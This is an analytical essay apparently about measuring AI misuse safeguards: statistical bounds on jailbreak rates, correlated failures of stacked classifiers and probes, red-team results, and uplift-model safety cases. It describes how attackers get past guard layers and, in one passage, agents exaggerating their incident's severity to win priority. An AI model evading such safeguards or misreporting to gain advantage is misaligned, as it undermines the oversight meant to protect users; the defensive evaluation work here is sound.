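To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts succeed, a developer needs about 30,000 attempts with no successes. If one attempt succeeds, the developer needs about 47,000 attempts in total, and if two succeed, about 63,000. With 100 attempts and no successes, the developer can claim only that the success rate is below about 3%.

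If the grader recognises 90% of harmful outputs, the developer needs about 33,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. If its specificity is 99%, it will also wrongly flag about 300 of 30,000 harmless outputs, and people will have to check each of these before the developer can call the test clean.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random attacks. Under the rule, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still work. Timm and colleagues estimate that the attack components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the 1,000 attacks were representative, as many as 300,000 working attacks could exist without contradicting the result.

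For tests with some failures, an exact confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the observed count. The usual 95% interval excludes a rate if it would produce at least as many failures as observed, or at most as many, less than 2.5% of the time. The familiar "plus or minus" formula works well for rates near 50% in large samples. In Young's comparison of guard models, it gives a margin of about plus or minus 2.6 percentage points for 1,445 prompts and 8.2 points for 145. For very rare events, its lower limit can be negative, so an exact interval is better.

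However, a confidence interval covers only the random variation from sampling similar prompts. Young gives Qwen3Guard-8B an accuracy of 85.3%, with an interval of 83.4% to 87.1%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections but 33.8% on the 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. Young suspects that the training data of some guard models included the public prompts. Whatever the reason, the narrow interval around 85.3% did not show how the filter would perform on new prompts.

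### Repeated prompts and convenient stopping

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but testers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of requests. Suppose the 30,000 clean tests consist of 300 requests with 100 versions of each. If all versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the developer has little more information than 300 tests would provide, and the upper bound is closer to 1% than to 0.01%. Yang and colleagues' benchmark contains 37,660 pairs of questions and answers, but they come from 269 points of a safety policy. The pairs are plenty for comparing models on those points, but they provide much less information about how a model handles harmful requests in general than 37,660 independent tests would.

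A common approximation for the number of independent tests that a clustered sample is worth is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the undefended model three times on each of 100 harmful requests, and the results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Their 300 attempts were therefore worth about 134 independent ones. The paper's interval for the 74% success rate is 69% to 79%, the width expected from 300 independent attempts. For estimating the success rate on harmful requests beyond those 100, allowing for the repeated requests widens the interval to about 67% to 81%.

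Testers can also resample whole groups to account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points. Many of its 65,704 pairs concerned the same paper. The researchers therefore resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the grader's error rates and applying the correction above. The resulting interval covers both grader error and sampling error. A safety tester could do the same with groups of related prompts.

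A developer can also get a misleading result by choosing when to stop. If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 tests has about a 5% chance of producing no failures. A team that makes ten such runs has about a 40% chance of at least one with no failures, and it could publish that run as proof that the rate is lower. The team may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because engineers often make a small change after a failure and start again, which feels like testing a new system even if the change had no effect. A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the number of tests in advance and reporting every run, or by using a sequential method that allows for repeated looks at the results.

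### The red-team counts again

The vulnerability rates in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are based on very small counts. We calculated the intervals below from Anthropic's counts, using the exact method and treating each query as an independent test.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
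| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The interval for the production system is so wide that its highest plausible rate is more than 200 times its lowest. It also overlaps with the interval for the last generation. Two rates can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little, so a direct test of the difference is better than checking for overlap.

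Participants found 14 vulnerabilities in these two systems together, and 22% of the queries went to the newer one, the production system. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production system. The chance of at most one turning up there is about 0.15, so luck alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the production system in about one of every seven such comparisons. Because 0.15 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, the counts don't establish that the production system is more robust, although they are some evidence that it is.

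If nobody had found the production system's one vulnerability, the probability would have been about 0.04, and the difference would have counted as statistically significant. More testing would help. If the production system had received as many queries as the last generation and its rate had stayed the same, participants would have found three or four vulnerabilities in it, and the comparison would have easily met that standard.

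Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because red-team queries aren't independent draws. An attacker who gets a refusal changes the next query, so a participant's queries can form a single line of attack. Someone who finds a weakness may use it to find another, or may stop looking. If one talented participant found several of the 13 vulnerabilities, they are weaker evidence about the system than the same number found by separate people. The number of participants may therefore be a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of queries. If Anthropic published each participant's queries and vulnerabilities, without names, outsiders could resample by participant and calculate a more realistic interval.

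Anthropic's participants also didn't draw their queries at random from a larger population, so the rate describes only what these people did with these rewards and questions. A more skilled group could find vulnerabilities at a rate above every interval in the table, even if the intervals were calculated correctly.

### Failures too rare to observe

A service that handles a billion requests a day and fails on one in a million would produce 1,000 failures a day. Showing by direct testing that the failure rate is lower than one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer tests.

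A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query might produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries or once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Estimating it for each query in a test set gives researchers more information than whether each test failed. They can see that some queries are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, even if none appeared in the test.

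The researchers then estimate how dangerous the worst query will be in a much larger set. They use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample gets bigger. Engineers also use it to estimate the height of rare floods. The researchers fit this pattern to the highest elicitation probabilities in their test and extend it to the larger set. They have checked their forecasts on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, and think the method would also work for billions of queries.

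*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same theory to forecast the worst-case risk on unseen queries. The researchers used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, for a total of 7,725 queries. From a random 30% of these, they forecast the risk for the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable at several levels of harm. But if they divided the paraphrases at random instead of keeping all versions of a request together, nearly every request in the larger group also had versions in the smaller one, which would make the test easier than forecasting the risk from entirely new requests.

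Both methods assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* studies changes in the number of queries but not in their kind, and suggests building the test set from previous usage. The assumption is reasonable for rare accidents in ordinary use, but much less so for attackers, who look for queries unlike those the developer has tested and can share a successful one with thousands of others.

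The forecasts also assume that the pattern among the worst queries in the test continues among even rarer ones. A flaw that affects only one unusual kind of request could break the pattern, and a test set without such a request would not reveal it. Developers can search for such flaws by optimising queries to cause harm. A successful search proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't show how often users will run into it, because the search is designed to find queries that ordinary users might never send.

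## Do several layers protect better than one?

Developers often justify a second layer by multiplication. If two layers each let through 10% of harmful requests, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, should get past both. This is correct if the layers' mistakes are independent, so that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the other. For any two layers, the formula is:

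share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two leakage rates, and ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. If both rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a combined leakage rate of 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, more than five times the 1% predicted by multiplying the rates. With a correlation of 1, both layers miss the same requests, and the second adds nothing. The correlation can also be negative, and at about −0.11 nothing would get past both layers.

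Karne tested two real layers, Gemma's refusals and Qwen3Guard. Multiplying their leakage rates gives the share of harmful requests that would get past both if the layers failed independently, about 32%. The actual share was 39%, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their failures.

### Why layers miss the same things

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when they began running several versions of a program side by side in case one had a bug. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes experiments in which separately written versions often failed together. Several versions were still much more reliable on average than one, but less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent. Keeping the programming teams apart can't remove the correlation entirely, because all the versions receive the same inputs and some inputs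 are harder than others.

Suppose that half of all harmful requests concern cyberattacks and half concern poisons. Two layers each miss 19% of the cyberattack requests and 1% of the poison requests, for an average of 10%. Even if their mistakes are independent within each subject, 1.8% of all harmful requests will get past both. If the second layer instead misses 1% of the cyberattack requests and 19% of the poison requests, only 0.19% will. The difference is larger when an attacker can choose her subject. If both layers are weak on cyberattacks, she can ask about those and get 3.6% of her requests past both, compared with 0.19% on either subject if the layers have opposite weaknesses.

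Littlewood and Strigini call the second arrangement tailored diversity and point out that the two best detectors may not make the best pair. To choose a good pair, a buyer needs each layer's leakage rate for each type of attack, not just its average.

A single fault can also disable every layer at once, which reliability engineers call common-cause failure. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which computers rely on to find addresses. Breaking into all 13 takes an attacker about 13 times as much work as breaking into one if she has to guess a different password for each, but little more if they all run software with the same flaw.

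AI safety layers have shared parts too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic found infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks while it was developing and red-teaming its classifiers. A bug in the code that passes conversations to the classifiers could switch off several of them at once, and testing each classifier separately would not reveal it.

### Blocking if either layer flags, or only if both do

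The multiplication argument assumes that the system blocks a request if either layer flags it. A system can instead require both layers to flag a request before blocking it. The table shows the results of each rule for two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of legitimate ones. The correlation applies to both kinds of mistake.

| Arrangement | Leakage rate | False refusal rate |
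|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 1% |
| Block if either flags, correlation 0 | 1% | 2.0% |
| Block if either flags, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Block if both flag, correlation 0 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Block if both flag, correlation 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.5% |

Blocking when either layer raises a flag reduces leakage but adds false refusals, and blocking only when both do has the opposite effect. Correlation between the layers' errors brings every result closer to that of a single layer. A developer could also reduce leakage by lowering the threshold of the layer it already has, so a fair test compares the pair with a single layer at the same false refusal rate.

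The two-stage cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. The small first classifier sends about 10% of traffic to a second one three times its size, which decides whether to block. Requiring both flags would normally let more harm through, because the larger classifier never receives what the small one misses. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal red-teaming.

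Running the small classifier on all traffic takes a third as much compute as running the large one on all traffic. Running the large one on a tenth of the traffic adds another tenth, for a total of about 43%. The rest of Anthropic's reduction in compute came from newer models and engineering improvements.

The later production version doesn't strictly require both the probe and the larger classifier to flag an exchange before blocking it. The probe determines which exchanges go to the classifier, but the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. A very high probe score can therefore lead to a block even if the classifier alone would have let the exchange through.

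In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a probe with two thresholds to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model to classify. One version made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. However, Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

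### Adding a different kind of detector

If correlated mistakes are the problem, a second layer should help more when it works differently from the first. Anthropic tested this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the recorded red-team exchanges it had used for its probe, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Combining a probe with a separate classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining two separate classifiers helped only modestly. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data.

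Anthropic chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks it used to measure the result, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. But the probe and classifier did almost as well together with equal weights, so the choice of weights probably explains little of the gain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that a probe and a weaker language-model monitor did better together than either did alone.

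*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of similar and different layers. It covers 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
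|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' result implies a correlation of about 0.43. Mistakes overlapped about as much between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. The text patterns had a slightly higher miss rate than the second judge but worked much better in combination with the first judge.

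Improving one layer doesn't always improve the whole system. When Yang added patterns for cloud systems, the pattern layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human as a miss. But the additions caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A vendor could truthfully advertise this improvement even though it would add no protection for a customer who already used three of those judges.

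One judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure applies only if a person reviews the referrals before the agent acts.

The pattern layer's good results may not carry over to other settings. Its developers had tuned it on some of the test actions and patched it after it missed others. It missed 53% of the harmful actions in the set it was least prepared for. Its mistakes overlapped considerably more with the judges' mistakes on a separate collection from another team, though still less than the judges' mistakes overlapped with one another. Nobody was trying to evade the layers in any of these tests, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

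### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layers against attackers who knew the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna and Llama 2, two small open models from 2023, and ran automated attacks to elicit 100 harmful behaviours. The safeguards were a filter for improbable text, a statistic that detects unusual tokens, a guard classifier, two probes, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a component that answers several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority. The results below are for Vicuna unless stated otherwise.

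The researchers distinguish three questions that people often treat as one: whether separate attacks on two safeguards succeed for the same behaviours, whether two safeguards miss the same prompts, and how often an attack defeats the full stack. The correlation formula applies to the second question, because every layer in a deployed system receives the same prompt.

Excluding the guard classifier, which blocked nearly everything, the correlations between pairs of safeguards across behaviours ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair's correlation was distinguishable from the 0.62 between separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model. Much of the agreement came from some behaviours being easier to obtain than others, so the correlations couldn't establish that safeguards shared weaknesses or show which ones would make a good pair.

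In the test of shared prompts, the improbable-text filter and one probe had a perfect correlation because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts that the attacks had produced. The unusual-token statistic blocked seven, the other probe blocked 30 and the guard classifier blocked 786.

The guard classifier was also the only safeguard that made a large difference, cutting attack success from 74% to 3%. But 19% of attempts got past it under a second kind of attack, even though this attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. With no safeguard, the second attack succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard may have given almost no protection against it. The comparison is rough because the researchers searched for attacks on the guarded and unguarded models separately, but a buyer who had seen only the first result would have expected much more protection.

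The assembled stack let through more attacks and refused more harmless prompts than the separate results predicted. Under these predictions, an attack succeeds against the stack only if it succeeded against every safeguard separately, and a harmless prompt is refused if any safeguard led to a refusal on its own.

| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted from single layers | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
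| Attack success, all seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Attack success, six without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven | 60% | 83% | 26% (the guard) |

Without the guard classifier, six layers together protected better than the best one alone, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair protected better than its stronger member alone. Adding six layers to the guard classifier lowered attack success by at most 0.7 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts.

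Interactions between the layers caused the assembled stack to refuse 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change the model's input rather than block it, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The harmless prompts were written to resemble the harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

On Llama 2, none of 300 attacks got past all seven layers, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt. Without the guard classifier, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

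These percentages are weak evidence about current commercial systems. Both models are small and old, each attack used a single message, and most of the safeguards were too weak at their chosen thresholds to contribute much. Combining several strong layers might add more protection, but the gain would be hard to measure with this method because correlations become unreliable when attacks rarely succeed. The prediction errors are more likely to generalize, since layers that alter one another's inputs can behave differently when combined. Developers can avoid relying on such predictions by testing the complete system with both attacks and legitimate requests.

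## Does a better score mean less harm?

Tests of a safety layer measure how often it fails, but harm also depends on how many people try to misuse the system and what they can do with the answers. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, expresses the expected harm from misuse as a product:

expected harm = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds despite the safeguards × average severity of a success

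A red team measures only the middle term. Halving that term would halve the harm if the other two stayed the same, but they may not, because the chance of an attempt depends partly on the system and its safeguards.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the whole product in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a collaboration with the UK's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. In their example, a hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the damage the assistant adds, in expected deaths or dollars per year, is below a threshold T.

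### From red-team hours to expected damage

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. A red team then tries to get the protected assistant to fulfil them. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same assistant without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Unlike an attack success rate, this curve shows how much help a persistent person can get and how long it takes.

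The rules favour the attackers. Red-teamers can start with the easiest requests, use other AI models and combine pieces of answers from many conversations. They earn a bonus for success. They own no shares in the developer, because someone who profits from the release has a reason not to try very hard.

Account bans need a separate test. Repeated bans would leave the red-teamers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results erratic. In the main test, they are therefore only told when they would have lost an account, and time is added to their score. A different red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

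The developer puts these times into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts estimate how many novices make an attempt each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how likely success is after a given time without the assistant. Tests of the unprotected assistant show how much it improves their chances. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a week with the unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) extra weeks. Then:

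chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance without safeguards after r/Q weeks

In this model, the novice makes the same progress but more slowly. Safeguards prevent harm only because some people give up before they succeed.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt some harmful project, and each success does $10 million of damage. With an unprotected assistant, a novice gets ten useful answers a week. The red team finds that getting those ten answers past the safeguards takes four extra working days, plus another day to replace a lost account. Each week of progress therefore takes two weeks.

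| Time before giving up | Novices | Success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 80 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 15 | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| 24 weeks | 5 | 4% | 20% | 8% |

A novice who spends 24 weeks with the protected assistant has the same 8% chance of success as one who spends 12 weeks with the unprotected one. Multiplying each chance by the number of novices gives 0.35 expected successes a year without the assistant, 3.0 with the unprotected assistant and 0.85 with the protected one. The unprotected assistant would therefore add $26.5 million of expected damage a year, and the protected one would add $5 million. If T is $6 million, the developer can release the protected assistant.

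The red team in this example could eventually get every request answered, yet the safeguards remove about 81% of the added damage. The best argument for the approach is that a safety layer may prevent most of the harm even if anyone can get past it with enough work.

However, the result depends heavily on how many novices persist, which no red team can measure. If ten novices instead of five persisted for 24 weeks, and 75 instead of 80 gave up after four, the protected assistant would add $7 million and fail, even though its safeguards and red-team results would be the same.

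### The assumptions behind the estimate

Clymer and colleagues state six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but think developers can choose values that overstate the risk.

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
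- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
- Novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The fourth assumption seems the most doubtful. An assistant could also encourage people who would never have tried otherwise, or help a capable person do more damage.

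The fifth can make safeguards look better than they are. Suppose the safeguards in the example made each week of progress take six. Someone who persisted for 24 weeks would have a 1% chance of success, compared with 4% if she had never used the assistant. The formula would then show the assistant preventing $3 million of damage a year. In reality, she would carry on without the assistant. A developer can correct this by never letting the estimated chance of success fall below the chance without the assistant.

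The wider safety case also depends on the red-teamers being more capable than typical novices, the requests being representative, and the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues support the claim about capability with the red-teamers' credentials, pay and access, and the claim about consistent behaviour with specific arguments about how models behave. In the example, they offer only "expert assessment" as evidence that the requests are representative and that the uplift model's assumptions and inputs are cautious.

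The safeguards can also weaken after release, when many more people look for ways past them and share what they find. The developer therefore keeps testing and promises that if the risk is heading above T, it will reduce the risk within one month, restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed T because novices still needed time to complete their projects. They concede that this approach would not work for harm that takes only a few days to carry out, and that the case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to enable harm.

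### The argument from residual harm

Residual harm is the harmful help a deployed system still gives after its safeguards have acted. Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that a single successful attack proves some residual harm exists, but showing that little remains requires evidence about the whole system, which published research rarely contains. On this view, a low attack success rate can't support a claim of low risk, however carefully testers measured it.

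*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues) criticises earlier evaluations for testing models alone, although deployed systems typically add content filters. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teams should prioritise testing against clear product safety specifications over abstract social biases or ethical principles.

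The asymmetry is real, but a single successful attack proves less than it may seem to. If a tester gets a harmful answer from a model with its filters switched off, the deployed system might have blocked it. Even an answer from the complete system could be wrong or useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that graders' scores measure whether an answer meets a criterion, not how much it could help someone do harm. So we need evidence about the whole system to show either that residual harm is present or that it is small.

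The theorem on perfect guards doesn't settle the question either. As Amer and colleagues note, it doesn't determine how likely a successful attack is or how much harm it would do, so someone still has to measure or estimate both. When there is too little evidence, *R-BED* sensibly requires the evaluator to record an upper bound on the remaining risk or explicitly decline to give one, and never to treat the risk as zero by default.

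The safety case partly meets the demand for whole-system evidence, because it includes bans, patches and the behaviour of attackers. But the critics could reasonably reply that it fills the largest gaps with expert opinion. How much this matters depends on how severe each leak is, what alternatives people have, and how much harm several permitted answers can do together, none of which is included in an ordinary leakage rate.

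### Leaks of different severity

Suppose a service lets 100 harmful outputs through, of which 99 do $100 of damage each and one does $1 million. An update that blocks 50 of the $100 outputs would halve the leakage rate but prevent only about 0.5% of the damage. An update that blocks only the $1 million output would stop 1% of the leaks but prevent 99% of the damage.

Some researchers weight each success by its severity. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 22.6% when each answer counts as either a success or a failure, but 52.7% with a weighted measure that also gives credit for partial leaks of information. Neither percentage measures how much of the possible harm occurred. Ten answers that each contain a tenth of a dangerous procedure might together be as bad as one complete answer, or they might all contain the same harmless tenth.

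Weighting failures by their monetary cost is closer to what an insurer needs. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, subtracts the expected cost of failures from the value of the system's work. It sets explicit limits on harms that nobody can reasonably price, so deployers don't have to decide how much successful customer service would compensate for a death.

Clymer and colleagues include severity in their risk estimate as the average damage per successful project. This is better than counting leaked answers, but an average is hard to estimate when most of the expected damage comes from a few extreme cases. If the experts are wrong about the damage by a factor of ten, the risk estimate will be too.

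### People can go elsewhere

If one assistant refuses a request, the person who made it can try another, search the internet or consult a textbook. The safety case therefore subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant, so a developer isn't held responsible for harm that would have happened anyway.

But this subtraction can hide harm when several developers use it. Suppose two companies each offer an unprotected assistant like the one in the example. If either withdrew its assistant, novices would use the other, and the expected damage would still be $30 million a year. Each company could truthfully report that its assistant adds no expected damage, although the two together add $26.5 million a year.

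If only one company installed the safeguards from the example, its test results would improve greatly, but novices could switch to the other company's assistant and the damage might not fall at all. If both companies installed them, damage could fall to about $8.5 million, as long as using the two assistants together gave novices no further advantage. The benefit of one company's safeguards depends partly on its competitors' safeguards, which differ widely, as FAR.AI's search costs showed.

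Safeguards can still reduce harm when people could switch to another model, because some won't bother and the other model may be less capable. Safeguards on the most capable model probably matter most, because nobody can get the same help elsewhere. A developer could report two risk estimates, one that counts competing assistants as part of the existing risk and one that excludes them. A large difference would show that the lower estimate depends on harm that competitors already make possible.

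### Permitted answers that add up

A layer can also judge every item correctly and still allow harm. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, consists of cases where the instruction and every page the agent reads are harmless on their own, but acting on them together would hurt the person the agent works for. One page might list a guest's allergy, another the ingredients of a dish, and a third which guest will get the dish. A filter that checks each page separately would flag none of them.

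People can exploit the same gap on purpose by spreading a project over many requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) therefore scores a defence by whether it flags a user before she completes a harmful task, not by how many individual requests it blocks. This is a much better measure of protection, but it assumes the provider can link all of a user's requests, even across sessions.

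*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a similar problem among AI agents that handle separate incidents. Two defences stopped agents from interfering with each other's resources, but an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get priority. In one case, this made another agent miss its deadline even though the defence had blocked direct interference. Such harm was rare in the tests, but a report of blocked violations would have left it out.

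The safety case handles this problem better than a leakage rate does. Red-teamers can split a request into parts and combine the answers, so the test measures what they learned rather than whether any single answer broke a rule. If the assistant freely answers every part, the red team will need almost no extra time and the estimated risk will be high. The method will still miss combinations that the experts didn't think to include in their set of requests.

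### Results with and without safeguards

An assistant can score well because its safeguards work or because it lacks dangerous knowledge. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) therefore argues that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards. A weak model may pass with safeguards that would be inadequate for a more capable successor. Even when a strong model passes, the public needs to know how much damage it could do if someone got past the safeguards or stole the model.

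The researchers illustrated the argument with four models that are now outdated. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated the models' capability with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger the filters. They then turned those questions into realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
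| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, but GPT-4o was far more likely to share it. Based on compliance rates alone, o1 would have looked about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a failure of o1's safeguards would probably have helped an attacker more. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs they used to classify the models were arbitrary.

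The safety case needs both results too, because the uplift model starts from the unprotected assistant and then adds the delay that safeguards cause. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving government institutes secure access to unprotected models so they can check the developers' results. Without that access, an outsider has to guess how much of a good score comes from the safeguards.

### A guardrail that raised safety scores

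Safety tests for agents measure what the agent does, so they should measure harm more directly than tests of what a model writes. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to study guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's action before the agent takes it. It compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents with a guardrail that checked their actions and could block them. The table compares the first and last of these. The workflow figures are scores out of 100 for staying within set boundaries, and the household figures are the percentage of simulated tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

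| Agent's model | Workflows, no guardrail | Workflows, guardrail | Household, no guardrail | Household, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

The guardrail raised the safety score of all four models on digital workflows, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. A developer who tested only workflows would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other three. The guardrail also used about 6.3 times as many tokens on workflows, and GLM's task completion score there fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

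Zhao and colleagues then gave Qwen false predictions to find out why its workflow score had improved. When they inverted the predictions, its safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the real ones, but its task completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. Replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5 points. Much of the apparent safety may therefore have come from interrupting the agent rather than from predicting harm.

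An agent that does almost nothing will rarely do harm, so safety scores for agents should be reported with a measure of completed work. The experiment shows that a guardrail can raise the safety score even when its predictions are wrong. It doesn't show that predictive guardrails are useless, since Gemini improved in both settings with little loss of completed work.

### What would settle the dispute

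Both sides accept that a refusal rate does not measure harm and that a claim of low risk needs evidence about the complete system. Clymer and colleagues call their own uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one path among several. The two sides disagree about whether cautious expert estimates can fill gaps in the evidence well enough to justify releasing a dangerous model. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain uplift model is generally better than none, although they warn that very cautious estimates would burden developers with false alarms.

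A controlled trial could test the disputed step. Researchers would give novices a long, harmless project as difficult as the harmful one and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would use the assistant with its safeguards, another would use it without them, and a third would use anything available to the public except that assistant. The safeguards would have to treat the project as forbidden. Before the trial, the developer would use its red-team results to predict how many people in the group with safeguards would succeed.

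If such predictions were accurate for several systems, a better red-team result would be good evidence of less harm. If people in the protected group did much better than predicted, the safety case would understate the risk. The third group would also show how much people can achieve with other models and sources.

The trial would be expensive. In the invented example, 8% of novices succeed after 12 weeks with the unprotected assistant and 3% with the protected one. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 300 people in each group. The trial would need fewer people if it measured how far each person gets, instead of only whether she finishes.

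Even a large trial would not show how long real criminals persist, because paid volunteers on a harmless project have different reasons to continue or give up. Developers could learn something about this by recording how long each banned user kept trying and whether she came back. Police investigations of past attempts could add cases in which the person used no AI system or moved between several.

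## What would an independent audit have to establish?

An audit starts with an existing claim. Suppose the operator of the invented service with a million exchanges claims that in September 2026 its safety layer caught 80% of harmful outputs and refused 0.02% of legitimate requests. An auditor has to decide whether that claim is true, so she has to examine what the operator counted, which system it measured and what it left out. An evaluator, by contrast, could send the service her own test requests and report the results.

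The two jobs overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "verification" for confirming a specific claim and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or a company, and calls for audits to include both. New tests are often the best way to check an old figure, but a new result alone doesn't show whether the old one was right, because the two tests may contain different requests, as SecureBio's and OpenAI's did.

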